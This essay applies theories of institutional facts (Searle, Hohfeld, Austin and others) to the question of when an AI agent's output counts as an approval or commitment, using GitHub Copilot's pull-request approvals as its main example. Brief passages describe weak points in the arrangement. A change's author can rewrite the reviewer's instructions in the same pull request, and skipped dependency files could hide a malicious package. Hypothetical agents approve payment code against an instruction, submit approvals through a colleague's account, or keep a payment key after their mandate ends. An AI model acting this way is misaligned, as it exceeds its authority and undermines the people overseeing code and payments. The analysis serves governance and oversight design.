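# When an AI agent's output counts as an approval, an authorization or a commitment

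## What an AI agent produces and what an institution needs

On 1 September 2026 GitHub, a website where software teams store their code and review one another's changes to it, gave its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, the option of approving those changes. Until then, Copilot could only comment. The announcement, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, describes two features. Every Copilot review now includes an "approval assessment", a line in its overview comment on whether the change looks ready to approve. This line does not affect whether the change can be added to the code. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the number the project requires.

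Organizations depend on institutional acts, which change what somebody may, must or can validly do. Examples are a manager approving an expense, a customer authorizing a payment and a shop promising a refund. AI agents now produce text and commands that organizations treat as institutional acts, and it is often hard to tell what gave the output that status. GitHub is a convenient first example because the company has documented, for each setting, when its agent's output counts.

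### Pull requests and required approvals

A software project keeps its code and the full history of changes in a shared store called a repository. Programmers do not usually edit the main version directly. They work on a parallel copy, called a branch, and save their work there in steps called commits. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another. Colleagues read the differences line by line, automated tests run, and the author makes corrections. Somebody then merges the branch, which adds the changes to the main code. A panel on the page shows whether the merge can go ahead and what is still missing. GitHub's *About pull requests* calls this panel the merge box.

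Anyone who can read a GitHub repository can review a pull request and mark the review "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes". On its own, "Approve" only signals an opinion. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that if an administrator protects the branch and requires a certain number of approving reviews, collaborators cannot merge until enough reviewers with write permission, meaning permission to change the repository, have approved. By default, this required approval does not apply to the repository's administrators.

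People's verdicts also have force only where a rule gives it to them. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, an approval from someone without write permission may appear in a separate list of reviews that do not affect merging. "Request changes" is only information unless a repository rule makes it block merging. People cannot approve their own pull requests. A verdict's position on the page does not reliably show whether it counts. In July 2026 the same guide said that Copilot's approvals appeared in the upper list, the one for reviews that count, although Copilot's reviews did not count.

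When a person asks Copilot to write a change, GitHub does not count that person's approval toward the required number, so somebody else has to approve the change before it can be merged. This holds even if the person has read every line and the approval is sincere and well founded.

### What the agent emits and what the harness does with it

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools to act on other systems. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it instructions and materials, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and enforces permissions.

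Some of the model's output is prose for a person to read, such as a remark about line 40 of a file. Some is structured data, which is text in a fixed layout with named fields that another program can process without interpreting a sentence. A tool call is structured data that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The harness treats it as a request to run the tool, and may refuse the request, refer it to a person first, or run the tool with whatever credentials the harness holds. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the loop continues until the task ends.

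Submitting a code review can be a tool call of this kind. Glama, a directory of tools for agents, lists a review tool whose inputs include the repository, the pull request number, the text of the review, and a field named "event", which can be APPROVE, REQUEST_CHANGES or COMMENT. GitHub's API for submitting reviews has the same field, and if a program leaves it blank, the review stays pending.

The text of a review matters a great deal to a human reader, but GitHub uses only the event field to determine whether the review is an approval. If a model writes "I approve this change without reservation" and sets the event to COMMENT, GitHub records a comment. If the event is APPROVE, GitHub records an approval even if the model writes a page of doubts. For an approval to count, the account that submits it also needs write permission, and the branch needs a rule that counts approvals.

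Copilot's reviewer is an agent in the full sense. It runs in a temporary development environment behind a firewall that administrators can configure, and GitHub keeps session logs of the tools it calls. Since July 2026, when GitHub made the feature generally available, the reviewer has also been able to use a team's internal tools and outside services such as issue trackers (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026).

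A related Copilot agent, the one that writes code, shows how a harness enforces a permission. Many repositories have workflows, scripts that automatically build or test each change and may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, by default, workflows on Copilot's changes do not start until a person presses a button. An administrator can now remove that step, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Software outside the model, controlled by a setting, holds the workflow back, so the safeguard does not depend on the model following an instruction.

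### Much the same verdict under two settings

In July 2026, GitHub told users that Copilot "always" left a "Comment" review. Its guide now uses "by default" instead of "always". Approvals are off unless somebody turns them on, and the feature is still in public preview.

GitHub lets administrators at three levels decide whether to turn on Copilot's approvals. Administrators of an enterprise, an account that can contain many organizations, can keep approvals off everywhere or leave the choice to each organization. An organization's administrators can turn them on for all or selected repositories, turn them off for all, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. A repository's administrators can turn them on or off and choose which files and folders they cover. A team could, for example, accept Copilot's approvals for documentation and tests but require a person to approve changes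 to login and payment code.

The two official descriptions of the file-path limit differ. In the announcement, administrators choose the paths that Copilot may approve. In the GitHub user guide, they control "which Copilot approvals count toward merge requirements", so Copilot could still submit an approval outside the permitted paths, but that approval would not count. The result may be the same for the team, but the announcement describes a limit on what the agent may do, while the guide describes a limit on which of its approvals are valid.

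GitHub also dismisses Copilot's approval if anyone adds commits after it, and somebody has to request a new review to get another. For human approvals, this dismissal is a setting that a repository may leave off, so the announcement is only partly right to say that Copilot's approvals are treated like a human reviewer's.

Suppose a repository requires one approval, and Copilot reviews a pull request that corrects the format of a date and finds nothing wrong. If approvals are off, Copilot's overview comment includes an assessment that the change is ready, but the merge box still shows a missing review and the author waits for a colleague. If approvals are on and the file is within the permitted paths, Copilot submits an approving review, which meets the requirement. The code is the same in both cases and the verdict is nearly the same. Only the setting differs, and an administrator may have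 chosen it months earlier without this pull request in mind. The setting supplies a constitutive rule ("X counts as Y in context C"), and without that rule the favourable verdict remains advice. Other vendors have similar arrangements; Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, for instance, puts the rule in a policy file inside the repository.

The same model does not give the verdict each time. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), in an update of 6 November, reports that reviews at the "Balanced" level of effort use three models and another to combine their findings, and that Copilot can switch models when the preferred one is unavailable. The power to approve belongs to a reviewer named Copilot, and the models behind that name can change, as the holders of an office do. Eleven days later, another update in GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced an option that lets Copilot choose its own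 level of effort for each pull request, up to a maximum in the settings. Two approvals under the same name can therefore rest on quite different amounts of scrutiny, though each review shows the level Copilot picked.

Copilot takes a project's custom review instructions from the branch under review, not from the main branch. GitHub presents this as a convenience, because a team can try new instructions before merging them. It also means the author of a change can alter, in the same pull request, the instructions Copilot follows in reviewing it, which matters more once approvals count.

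### What a required approval was for

The usual purpose of requiring an approval is to have a second person look. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, an article for the German site KIberblick, observes that the rule checks only the number of approvals. In many teams, the required approval is a technical means of keeping a promise made in a certification, a customer contract or an internal policy on the separation of duties. If Copilot supplies the approval, the software rule is still satisfied, but what it was meant to secure has changed. Whether the promise has been kept depends on its wording, since Copilot's approval may satisfy a promise of "one approval" but not one of review by "a second developer". Cornelißen concludes that developers should not turn the feature on without talking to whoever made the promise, and that seems right.

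Cornelißen also notes that Copilot's reviews skip certain file types, including the files that list the outside packages a program depends on. Attackers could use these files to slip a malicious package into a project, so Cornelißen advises teams to exclude them from the paths that Copilot may approve. Cornelißen does not settle whether Copilot would approve a pull request that changed only these files, and suggests that teams find out in a test repository.

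A fair counterargument is that people also approve changes without reading them. Cornelißen gives the example of a bot that opens thirty pull requests a week to update packages, until somebody starts approving them without reading, and argues that a machine review that examines the changes is better than a human review that doesn't. The general point is sound, but the example fits it poorly because package updates consist largely of edits to files that Copilot skips. The argument is stronger for a person who maintains an internal tool alone and would otherwise get no review.

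In late August, days before the approval feature appeared, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests that bots write, including those from Copilot's own cloud agent. One agent can now propose a change and another review it. GitHub's documentation still advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. Cornelißen reads this advice as a deliberate choice to leave responsibility with the customer. That may be right, but it leaves open who inside the customer's organization has taken on that responsibility.

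### Approval, authorization and commitment

An approval is a favourable verdict on a particular thing, and it removes an institutional block to that thing. Copilot's approving review is an approval because it concerns one pull request in a particular state and satisfies a condition for merging. The approval assessment is also a favourable verdict, but it isn't an approval because it doesn't remove a block.

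An authorization grants someone or something the power or permission to act, within limits. An administrator who lets Copilot approve changes to the documentation folder has authorized Copilot but has not approved any change. A company that lets a purchasing agent spend up to $200 an order has authorized purchases that nobody has thought of yet.

A commitment is a debtor's obligation to a creditor to do something once a condition holds. Suppose a shop's support agent tells a customer that the shop will refund any item returned by Friday. If that statement binds the shop, the shop is the debtor, the customer is the creditor, and the item's return by Friday is the condition. An administrator can turn off Copilot's approvals by changing a setting, but the shop cannot cancel its obligation that way.

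For each of these acts, we can ask whether the agent's output gets its force from the words, the tool call, the rule behind them or the way people respond. We can also ask who can confer that force, and whether an agent can hold that power itself. On GitHub, an administrator decides on a settings page whether an agent's output counts as an approval. Elsewhere, an output can start to work as an approval even though nobody with the power to decide this has done so, as when colleagues begin treating an agent's summary as a sign-off. If code merged on an agent's approval fails, somebody should have to answer for the approval. That could be the administrator who changed the setting, the author who pressed the merge button or the company that built the reviewer, but perhaps none of them can properly answer for it.

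## How something comes to count as something else

The best-known account of how institutions create facts comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who developed it in *Speech Acts* (1969), *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010). Searle asks how some facts can be objective even though they exist only because people believe in them. Anyone who denies that a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill is wrong, yet nothing in the chemistry of the paper makes it money. An approving review from an AI agent raises the same puzzle. The review is a few fields of structured data, yet a company lets new code into its product because of it.

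### Rules that create what they govern

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes regulative rules from constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern things people could do anyway, as a rule about which side of the road to use governs driving. Constitutive rules make an activity possible, and without the rules of chess there would be no chess. These rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a bill issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle calls facts that depend on constitutive rules institutional facts. He contrasts them with brute facts, such as the distance from the earth to the sun, which would hold without any institutions.

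The Y term adds what Searle calls a status function, a function that a thing can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives the example of a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall slowly decays until only a line of stones remains. If people still treat the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross, the stones keep people out as the wall did, although anyone could step over them.

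Statuses matter because they come with rights, duties and permissions, which Searle calls deontic powers. These give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they feel like doing. Someone who has promised to give a lecture has a reason to get up in the morning even if they would rather stay in bed. Similarly, a developer who wants to release a change tonight has a reason to wait if a required approval is missing.

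All of this depends on collective acceptance. In *Making the Social World*, Searle allows that grudging recognition is enough. A developer who thinks Copilot's approvals are worthless still accepts them in this sense by treating the merge requirement as met.

In his later work, Searle gives language a larger role. Statements are supposed to match the world, while orders and promises are supposed to get the world to match them. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he says declarations do both at once, because they make something the case by representing it as the case. For example, a chair can adjourn a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned". He holds that people create and maintain every institutional fact through representations of this form, even when nobody makes an explicit declaration.

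For example, when a code review has the word APPROVE in its event field, the change becomes approved, under the right conditions, because the review represents it as approved. Such an approval resembles what Searle calls an assertive declaration, in which somebody first finds a fact and then assigns a status, as a court does when it pronounces a defendant guilty. Copilot's "approval assessment" states a finding but does not give the change the status of approved.

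### X, Y and C in a code review

If one rule makes X count as Y, another rule can make Y count as something else. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise counts as entering a contract. A similar series of rules can apply to an agent's code review.

| X | counts as Y | in context C |
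|---|---|---|
| A tool call with the event set to APPROVE | An approving review | GitHub, when the account may review the pull request |
| An approving review from Copilot | A required approval | A protected branch, with Copilot's approvals turned on and the files inside the permitted paths |
| Enough required approvals | Satisfaction of the review requirement for merging | The same branch |
| A change merged with a required approval | A change that has had independent review | A customer contract, if its wording allows this |

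Switching off Copilot's approvals changes the context in the second row, but in practice it also affects X, because Copilot then only comments. The limit on file paths is a clearer example, if GitHub's user guide is right that the limit decides which approvals count. When Copilot approves a change outside the permitted paths, X is present, but the approval fails to count as Y only because of C.

The last row is easy to overlook because GitHub doesn't control it. The company and its customer settled it when they signed the contract, whereas an administrator can change the second row in a moment.

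The switch can also be described as a change to the rule itself. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a dissertation that turns Searle's formula into a logic for computers, includes counts-as rules that change other rules. For instance, a government's vote counts as enacting a new rule. On this model, an administrator's click counts as adopting the rule that Copilot's approvals are valid here, provided the organization has put that administrator in charge of the setting. Both descriptions predict the same merges, but they differ on who makes the rule. Under the first, GitHub wrote one rule with a blank for customers to fill in, while under the second, each customer makes its own rule.

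### The argument that an output needs a rule

Searle did not write about AI agents, but his account supports an argument about them:

1. An institutional act changes what somebody may, must or can validly do.
2. No feature of an output taken by itself, such as its wording, format or accuracy, makes such a change.
3. So an output with institutional force gets that force from the way people treat outputs of its sort.
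4. People who treat a sort of output this way accept a rule that it counts as a certain act.
5. So an output has institutional force only through a counts-as rule.

The first premise is a definition. Searle illustrates the second with a dog watching American football. The dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see a touchdown, although the same light reaches its eyes as a person's. The physical scene does not contain what makes the event a touchdown. Similarly, nobody could tell from the text of a favourable review alone whether it satisfies a merge requirement.

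Someone might object that an approval in software can work without anyone accepting it as one. GitHub's servers refuse to merge a change that lacks the required approvals, so the merge block works like the wall, and an approval removes it.

This is a good objection about the mechanism, but the mechanism only determines what people are able to do. If a software fault turned the merge box green for a change that nobody had reviewed, developers could merge it, but the company's rule would still forbid them to, and a manager could fairly complain if they did. Likewise, administrators whom the merge block does not bind can merge without an approval even where company policy forbids it. So the second premise still holds, provided that we distinguish being able to merge from being permitted to.

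The fourth premise is weaker, and Searle gives a counterexample to it. A group of people may say that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, and so treat her as the boss without any prior rule about bosses. Similarly, a software team whose only senior developer is away might agree to go by an agent's verdict on a single urgent fix. The verdict would have force within the team, even though no general rule gave it that force. The conclusion should therefore be that an output has institutional force only if people accept it as having a status. This acceptance usually takes the form of a general rule, which is almost the only practical form when an agent produces hundreds of reviews a week.

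### Rules that people have reason to follow

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala offer a different account in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2015). They hold that institutions are rules in equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. Two groups of herders who want to avoid fighting over land might use a river as the boundary, with one group grazing to the north and the other to the south. If each expects the other to keep to its side, neither gains by crossing.

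For Hindriks and Guala, saying that land north of the river "counts as" the northern group's property is shorthand for ordinary regulative rules about who may graze where. Hindriks (2013), in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, had already argued that constitutive rules differ from regulative rules mainly in wording, because they leave implicit the rights and duties that regulative rules state openly. In the same way, "Copilot's approval counts as a required approval" would be short for "if Copilot has approved, that part of the block on merging is gone". This translation seems right, and it undermines Searle's account less than one might expect, since the Y term was always meant to convey rights and duties.

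The equilibrium account is most useful when a team's practice differs from its software settings. An administrator might turn on Copilot's approvals while the team's members still always wait for a human reviewer, because the lead engineer scolds anyone who doesn't. The software then counts approvals that the team disregards. In another team, everybody might wait for a favourable comment from the agent before merging, even though the software requires no approvals. An auditor who looked only at the settings would misjudge both teams.

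Some economists and philosophers go further and try to explain institutions without acceptance. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *What is Money?*, argue that actions and incentives fully explain institutional objects such as money, borders and property. The economist Carl Menger had earlier explained how money could arise among people who each pursue their own interest. But Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, finds that Menger's assumption of self-interest leaves the rights and obligations involved in institutions unexplained.

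When something goes wrong after an approval, people argue about rights and obligations. Incentives can explain why everyone on a team merges code on the agent's say-so, since it is quick and nobody gets into trouble, but they do not establish whether a developer was entitled to do so. Guala's *Understanding Institutions* (2016) addresses this by modeling an obligation as a disadvantage that comes with breaking a rule. This works well for obligations that somebody enforces, but badly for a promise to a customer who never discovers that the company has broken it, because the company still owed the customer something.

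### What makes the approval and what makes the rule

Someone who asks why a review counts as an approval can be asking which conditions the review met or why those are the conditions. In Brian Epstein's *The Ant Trap* (2015), the facts that satisfy the conditions are the "grounds" of a social fact, and the facts that put the conditions in place are the "anchors" of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) compares this to the difference between what a word means and what gives it that meaning. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, also separates theories of social construction from theories of what it produces.

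The grounds of a Copilot approval include the event field and the location of the changed files. Its anchors include the way GitHub programmed its servers, the administrator's choice of setting, and whatever gave that administrator the job. Epstein denies that collective acceptance is always the anchor, and his view is attractive for software because few developers have any attitude toward GitHub's rule about file paths. Searle could answer that they accept a broader rule, that the project requires whatever the merge box requires. That answer is fair, but the acceptance it describes is so general that much of the explanation has to come from the people who configure the software.

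The distinction between grounds and anchoring helps diagnose a bad approval. If someone adds a commit after Copilot has approved, one of the approval's grounds is gone, and GitHub dismisses the approval. If the administrator who turned approvals on had no authority from the company to do so, the problem is in the anchoring, even if every ground is in place. GitHub's software will keep applying the rule, and inspecting individual reviews won't reveal that the company never properly adopted it.

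Philosophers dispute how sharp the distinction between grounds and anchors is, and the GitHub setting illustrates why. If GitHub has one rule for all its customers, whether the setting is on or off is one of the conditions for an approval to count, and so a ground. If each repository has its own rule, turning the setting on helps to anchor that rule. In practice, it is enough to check both the conditions and the authority behind them.

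### Verdicts that track something else

The philosopher Ásta, in *Categories We Live By* (2018), starts with the people who give others a status. One of her examples is a baseball umpire, who tries to judge whether the ball passed through the strike zone. The umpire's call, however, makes the pitch a strike in the game. Ásta says that the umpire confers the status, and she calls the feature the umpire is trying to track the base property. The call stands even when the umpire misjudges the base property.

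In code review, the base property is roughly whether the change is sound, and the status is "approved". A change with a serious bug is still approved if a careless reviewer whose approvals count misses the bug and approves it. Greater accuracy therefore does not give an agent more institutional force. An agent that was right about every change in a repository could not approve any of them if its approvals did not count there.

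Ásta also describes statuses that people confer informally, such as being popular, often without realizing what they are responding to. Colleagues might begin to treat an agent as the team's reviewer because its comments are long and confident, while sincerely believing they are responding to its accuracy. Searle's account is less useful here because it emphasizes accepted rules. Ásta's account focuses on who confers the status and what they are in fact responding to, both of which a team can investigate.

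### Records, and statuses with nothing to bear them

"X counts as Y" suggests that some object, the X, always has the status. Smith and Searle (2003) debate this in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange named after Searle's book. The philosopher Barry Smith points out that an IOU records a debt but is not the debt itself, and that a trace on a bank's computer represents money but is not money. He also imagines a family that owned a painting for ninety years before anyone produced documents to show it. Searle concedes the point about bank money and adds that an obligation outlasts the words that created it, so the X is often no longer needed once the Y exists.

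Searle later adopted Smith's name for such cases, "free-standing Y terms". A corporation is an example, because no physical object is the corporation. In these cases the rights and duties belong directly to people, just as a blindfold chess player has a queen without having a piece of wood.

An agent's run may last a few minutes and leave only records, but an approval given during it stays in force until somebody withdraws it or the system dismisses it. A promise can outlast even the records. If a shop's support agent makes a binding promise of a refund and the shop then deletes the transcript, the shop still owes the refund, although the customer may have trouble proving it.

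Smith's later work, including *How to Do Things with Documents* (2012), gives documents a larger role. Smith uses the term "document acts" for what people do with documents, such as signing, stamping, filling in, countersigning and registering them. Unlike spoken words, documents last, and they can collect further signatures as they move between offices. This account fits a code review better than Searle's spoken examples do, because a reviewer submits one by filling in a form that other people and programs then act on.

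The lack of a record can also limit what a status allows people to do. Searle reports the economist Hernando de Soto's observation that many people in poorer countries cannot borrow against land their neighbours recognize as theirs, because they have no title deed. Similarly, if a developer studies a colleague's change and tells them in the corridor that it is fine, the colleague may take this as approval, but the merge box will not change.

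Smith's sharpest objection is that people can be mistaken about what counts as what. A murderer who hides the body and alters the property register may count as the owner of the victim's house in everyone's eyes without being the owner. Searle replies that calling someone the real owner applies preferred criteria for ownership, which should prevail over what people happen to believe. This reply seems correct, and it also applies to an approval that an agent submits through a colleague's account without permission. GitHub's system counts the approval, but the company using GitHub requires the colleague's own judgement, so the approval is a forgery by the company's criteria. Such disputes are about whose criteria prevail, and Searle says his theory does not resolve them.

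### Whether people must accept each instance

If statuses depend on acceptance, it is natural to wonder whether somebody has to accept each particular approval. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, compares two ways of making institutional facts. Some come one at a time: a person becomes president only if others swear in and accept that very person. Others come "wholesale", when people accept a general rule and everything that meets its conditions has the status automatically. Thomasson's principle for statuses that attach to existing things can be put like this:

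*x* is a *K* if and only if it meets conditions that people collectively accept as sufficient for being a *K*.

The principle doesn't require anyone to have thought about *x*. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, illustrates this with a ten-dollar bill that drops from the printing press straight into a crack in the floorboards. Although no one ever sees it or has a belief about it, it is still a ten-dollar bill.

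GitHub's rule for Copilot's approvals applies to all of them, with no separate decision about each one. If Copilot approves thirty changes overnight and nobody opens the reviews, each one counts as an approval from the moment it meets the conditions. It would be a mistake to say the next morning that these were only suggestions because no person had looked at them. Someone who thinks an unread approval shouldn't count is objecting to the rule, and the remedy is to change it.

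A company could instead adopt a rule under which an agent's favourable review counts as an approval only once a named engineer has accepted it. This would resemble Khalidi's example of permanent residents, who have that status only if officials decide that they qualify. Even if the officials make a factual mistake about an applicant, their decision usually determines the status. Under such a rule, an output that nobody has read is not an approval, however good it is.

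Thomasson calls the difference between the two cases superficial, since the one-at-a-time rule just includes acceptance of the particular thing among its conditions. This is logically correct, but for a company, choosing between the two may be the most important decision in the arrangement, because that one condition determines whether a person's attention is needed.

People who accept a wholesale rule may also know little about it. Thomasson argues that the people whose acceptance creates an institutional kind cannot all be ignorant of its conditions, or massively wrong about them, as everyone once could be about the nature of gold. Yet an administrator can turn on Copilot's approvals without knowing exactly how the path limit works. The administrator presumably accepts that whatever GitHub's system counts will count here. This is consistent with Thomasson's argument, which allows outsiders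 to a group to be ignorant of conditions that the group has laid down. But it means a team can be bound by conditions that only the vendor's engineers understand.

### Institutional facts that nobody has noticed

The lost banknote belongs to a practice that everyone knows about. A separate question is whether a whole practice of approval could exist without any of its participants noticing. Thomasson and Khalidi both point out that an economy can be in recession even if nobody has the concept of a recession. Khalidi reports that Searle came to accept this in 2010, describing such facts as "systematic fallouts" of institutions like money that do depend on people's attitudes toward them. Khalidi also thinks that a border skirmish could grow into a war that no one at the time regarded as a war, but he doubts that war or money could exist if nobody had any such concept.

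Searle allows that an institution such as money may have evolved without anybody thinking that they were giving certain objects a new function. But he insists that at least some participants must understand, consciously or not, what the objects are for. In his terms, an effect that nobody intends or understands is not part of how people use the thing.

In the team where everyone waits for the agent's favourable comment, that comment may have become an approval even if no member has ever described it as a requirement. One way to find out is to ask how the others would react if somebody merged without one. If they would only be surprised, waiting for the comment is a habit, but if they would object that the person wasn't allowed to merge, they already treat the comment as removing a block. *Social Ontology and Social Normativity* (Donohue, 2020) gives this test some theoretical support. It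 explains social obligations and permissions as shared prescriptions, backed by a group's dispositions to watch for violations and to punish or blame people who commit them. A group can have such dispositions long before anything triggers them, so an agent's comment could acquire force within a team before anyone noticed. It would not follow that the company had agreed to it.

Unread approvals can also add up to a fact of the recession type. Each approval may be valid under a rule the company knowingly adopted, while the share of changes that any person has read falls close to zero. No one decided on that result, and no entry in the review history records it. It gives nobody a new right or permission, but a customer relying on human review would want to know about it.

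## Who can perform an institutional act, and whether it takes a mind

A rule that makes an output count as an approval usually also limits whose output can count. GitHub counts a review toward a merge requirement only if the reviewer's account has write permission, and a signature normally binds a company only if the signatory has authority to sign for it. AI agents complicate this because they often hold passwords and keys that let them act where no rule has given them authority. If approving or promising requires an intention, it is also unclear whether software can do either.

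### Power, permission and ability

In two articles published in 1913 and 1917, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished legal powers from duties and permissions. A duty is something a person must do, a permission (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") covers what they may do, and a power is the ability to change someone's legal position. If a car's owner offers to sell it, the person who receives the offer has the power to create a contract by accepting. The owner then has a "liability", which here means only that the other person can change the owner's legal position. Someone who lacks a power has a "disability". Their attempt to make the change fails, though it may not break any rule.

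The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed a similar contrast in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A thief breaks the law, but if someone's will lacks the required witnesses, the will is void and no law has been broken. Hart denied that this nullity is a punishment. The law against theft would still set a standard of conduct without its penalty, whereas a rule requiring witnesses would be pointless if wills were valid without them.

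Ability is also different. A thief who sells a stolen car can hand over the keys and take the money, but the buyer generally does not become the owner.

The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave institutional power a formal definition in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). They write A ⇒ₛ B for "in institution *s*, A counts as B", a relative of Searle's formula, and EₓA for "agent *x* brings it about that A". An agent then has the power to bring about B by means of A if:

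EₓA ⇒ₛ EₓB

For example, a registrar who brings it about that certain words are spoken counts as bringing it about that two people are married. Under Jones and Sergot's principle (A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B), if A counts as B in institution *s*, then it is a constraint of *s* (written Dₛ) that if A holds, so does B. The subscript limits the consequence to that institution, so a marriage that one church recognizes need not exist for another.

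The formula contains no condition about permission. Jones and Sergot illustrate this with a case from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to bring up their children in the church's faith. If a priest marries them without the promise, the church may punish the priest, but the marriage is still valid under its own rules.

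The Federal Court of Australia's tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) contains a secular counterpart. Ian Celantano, an officer of the Australian Taxation Office, had legal authority to waive any amount of interest on unpaid tax, but an internal policy set a maximum of $75,000 for officers of his seniority. If he had knowingly waived more, he would have broken the policy but stayed within his legal authority. He never knowingly did so, because he believed that the policy limited his authority too.

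The same distinction applies to an agent's instructions. Suppose a team tells its reviewing agent never to approve changes to payment code, but the repository's settings count the agent's approvals for every file. The instruction prohibits the agent from approving these changes but doesn't remove its power to do so. If the agent approves one anyway, it has disobeyed, but the approval still counts. To prevent that, the team has to remove the power, for instance by changing the settings so that the agent's approvals don't count for payment files.

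### A mandate that has ended and a key that still works

In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) offer a method for finding mismatches between power and ability in a design before anyone misbehaves. They are concerned about agents that combine steps available to them and so gain access their designers never intended, and they cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the platform Hugging Face.

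The paper models what can happen as a Petri net, a kind of diagram for processes that run side by side. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent actions. A transition is enabled when every place that feeds it holds enough tokens. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in other places. The arrangement of tokens at a given moment is the marking, *M*, and each transition has a list of agents that can fire it. An agent *a* can perform action *t* at *M* if *a* is on the list for *t* and *t* is enabled at *M*.

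Separately, Marino and colleagues keep an institutional state, *I*, which is the set of powers and duties in force. They write pow(*a*,*t*) for *a*'s power to perform *t*, and duty(*a*,*t*) for *a*'s duty to perform it. Rules add or remove these positions whenever a transition fires. Where each position covers a single action, their two tests are:

- **Legitimacy:** if *a* can perform *t* at *M*, then pow(*a*,*t*) is in *I*.
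- **Groundedness:** if pow(*a*,*t*) or duty(*a*,*t*) is in *I*, then *a* is capable of *t*, and *t* is enabled at *M* or at some marking reachable from it.

A state that passes both tests is aligned. In the paper's example, loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection, a broker selling goods for an owner goes bankrupt. The broker loses the power to sell them, but the goods are still in the shop.

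A company's payment agent can be in the same position. Suppose that to pay an invoice, the agent needs money in the account, an instruction from the treasurer, and a key that the bank's system accepts. The instruction gives the agent a duty to pay, which ends when it pays. The treasurer can also end the agent's mandate, which removes its power to pay, but the bank's system would still accept the key because nobody has linked it to the mandate.

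| What has happened | Agent can pay | Power to pay | Duty to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Not until instructed | Yes | No | Aligned |
| Instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Aligned |
| Instruction, then end of mandate | Yes | No | Yes | Ability without power |
| Instruction, then deletion of key | No | Yes | Yes | Power and duty that the agent cannot carry out |
| Instruction, end of mandate, then deletion of key | No | No | Yes | Duty that the agent cannot carry out |

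The third row is the dangerous one because the bank's system will accept a payment that the agent no longer has the power to make. In the fourth row, a security team has deleted the key while the mandate continues, so the agent is still supposed to pay the supplier but can't. If somebody could issue a new key, payment would still be reachable, and the power and duty would pass the test.

Marino and colleagues prove that changing the rules about powers and duties never changes what agents are able to do. In their model the institutional state only records events, so every sequence of actions that was possible before a rule change is still possible after it. So if an agent is able to do something it has no power to do, another policy document won't remove that ability. Somebody has to delete the key or put a check in front of it. If the agent has a power it cannot use, the repair is to change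 the rules so that the power ends. The other way to repair these mismatches is to renew the mandate to match the key, or to issue a key to match the mandate. Marino and colleagues set these repairs aside unless there is an independent reason for them, because they give the agent more authority or reach merely to make the design consistent.

The last row of the table is a reason to make both kinds of repair together. Deleting the key removes the unauthorized ability but leaves a duty that nobody can fulfil. In the repaired version of the broker example, bankruptcy ends both the ability to sell and the duty. For the payment agent, the equivalent would be a single procedure that ends the mandate, deletes the key and cancels outstanding instructions.

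The model has gaps that matter for real agents. It has powers and duties but no prohibitions, so Makinson's priest and a tax officer who exceeds an internal limit would both appear perfectly aligned. It also does not settle whether an act without power takes effect. If the agent pays after its mandate has ended, the rule that payment ends the duty still applies, and the model records the duty as fulfilled. A court might instead hold that the payment was void, that it was valid because the supplier reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority, or that it stands until somebody has it set aside. Marino and colleagues say that they do not determine this. No diagram of tokens could determine it, because the answer depends on the institution's rules for acts without power.

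### Failed acts and insincere ones

Even an AI agent with a valid mandate might seem to lack a human official's intention to approve, pay or promise. The English philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that an act can be complete even if the speaker lacks the thoughts or intentions that should go with it. Austin called such cases abuses and distinguished them from misfires, in which the act is not performed at all. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a new ship and shouts out a name has not named the ship, so this is a misfire. A person who promises to pay without meaning to has still promised, so this is an abuse. Austin pointed out that otherwise swindlers could escape every promise by claiming that they had privately not meant it.

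Copilot's approval of a file outside the permitted paths is a misfire, if GitHub's guide is right about how the limit works. A support agent's promise of a refund is harder to classify, because the agent may have no intentions of any kind. A person who promises insincerely commits an abuse by misusing the practice of promising, and the promise still binds. The agent's promise is similar in that the words are in order and the intention is missing, but the insincere person has a mind. If the agent has none, its promise could belong with acts done by accident or under duress, which Austin also set aside and about which we often hesitate to say that the person did the thing at all.

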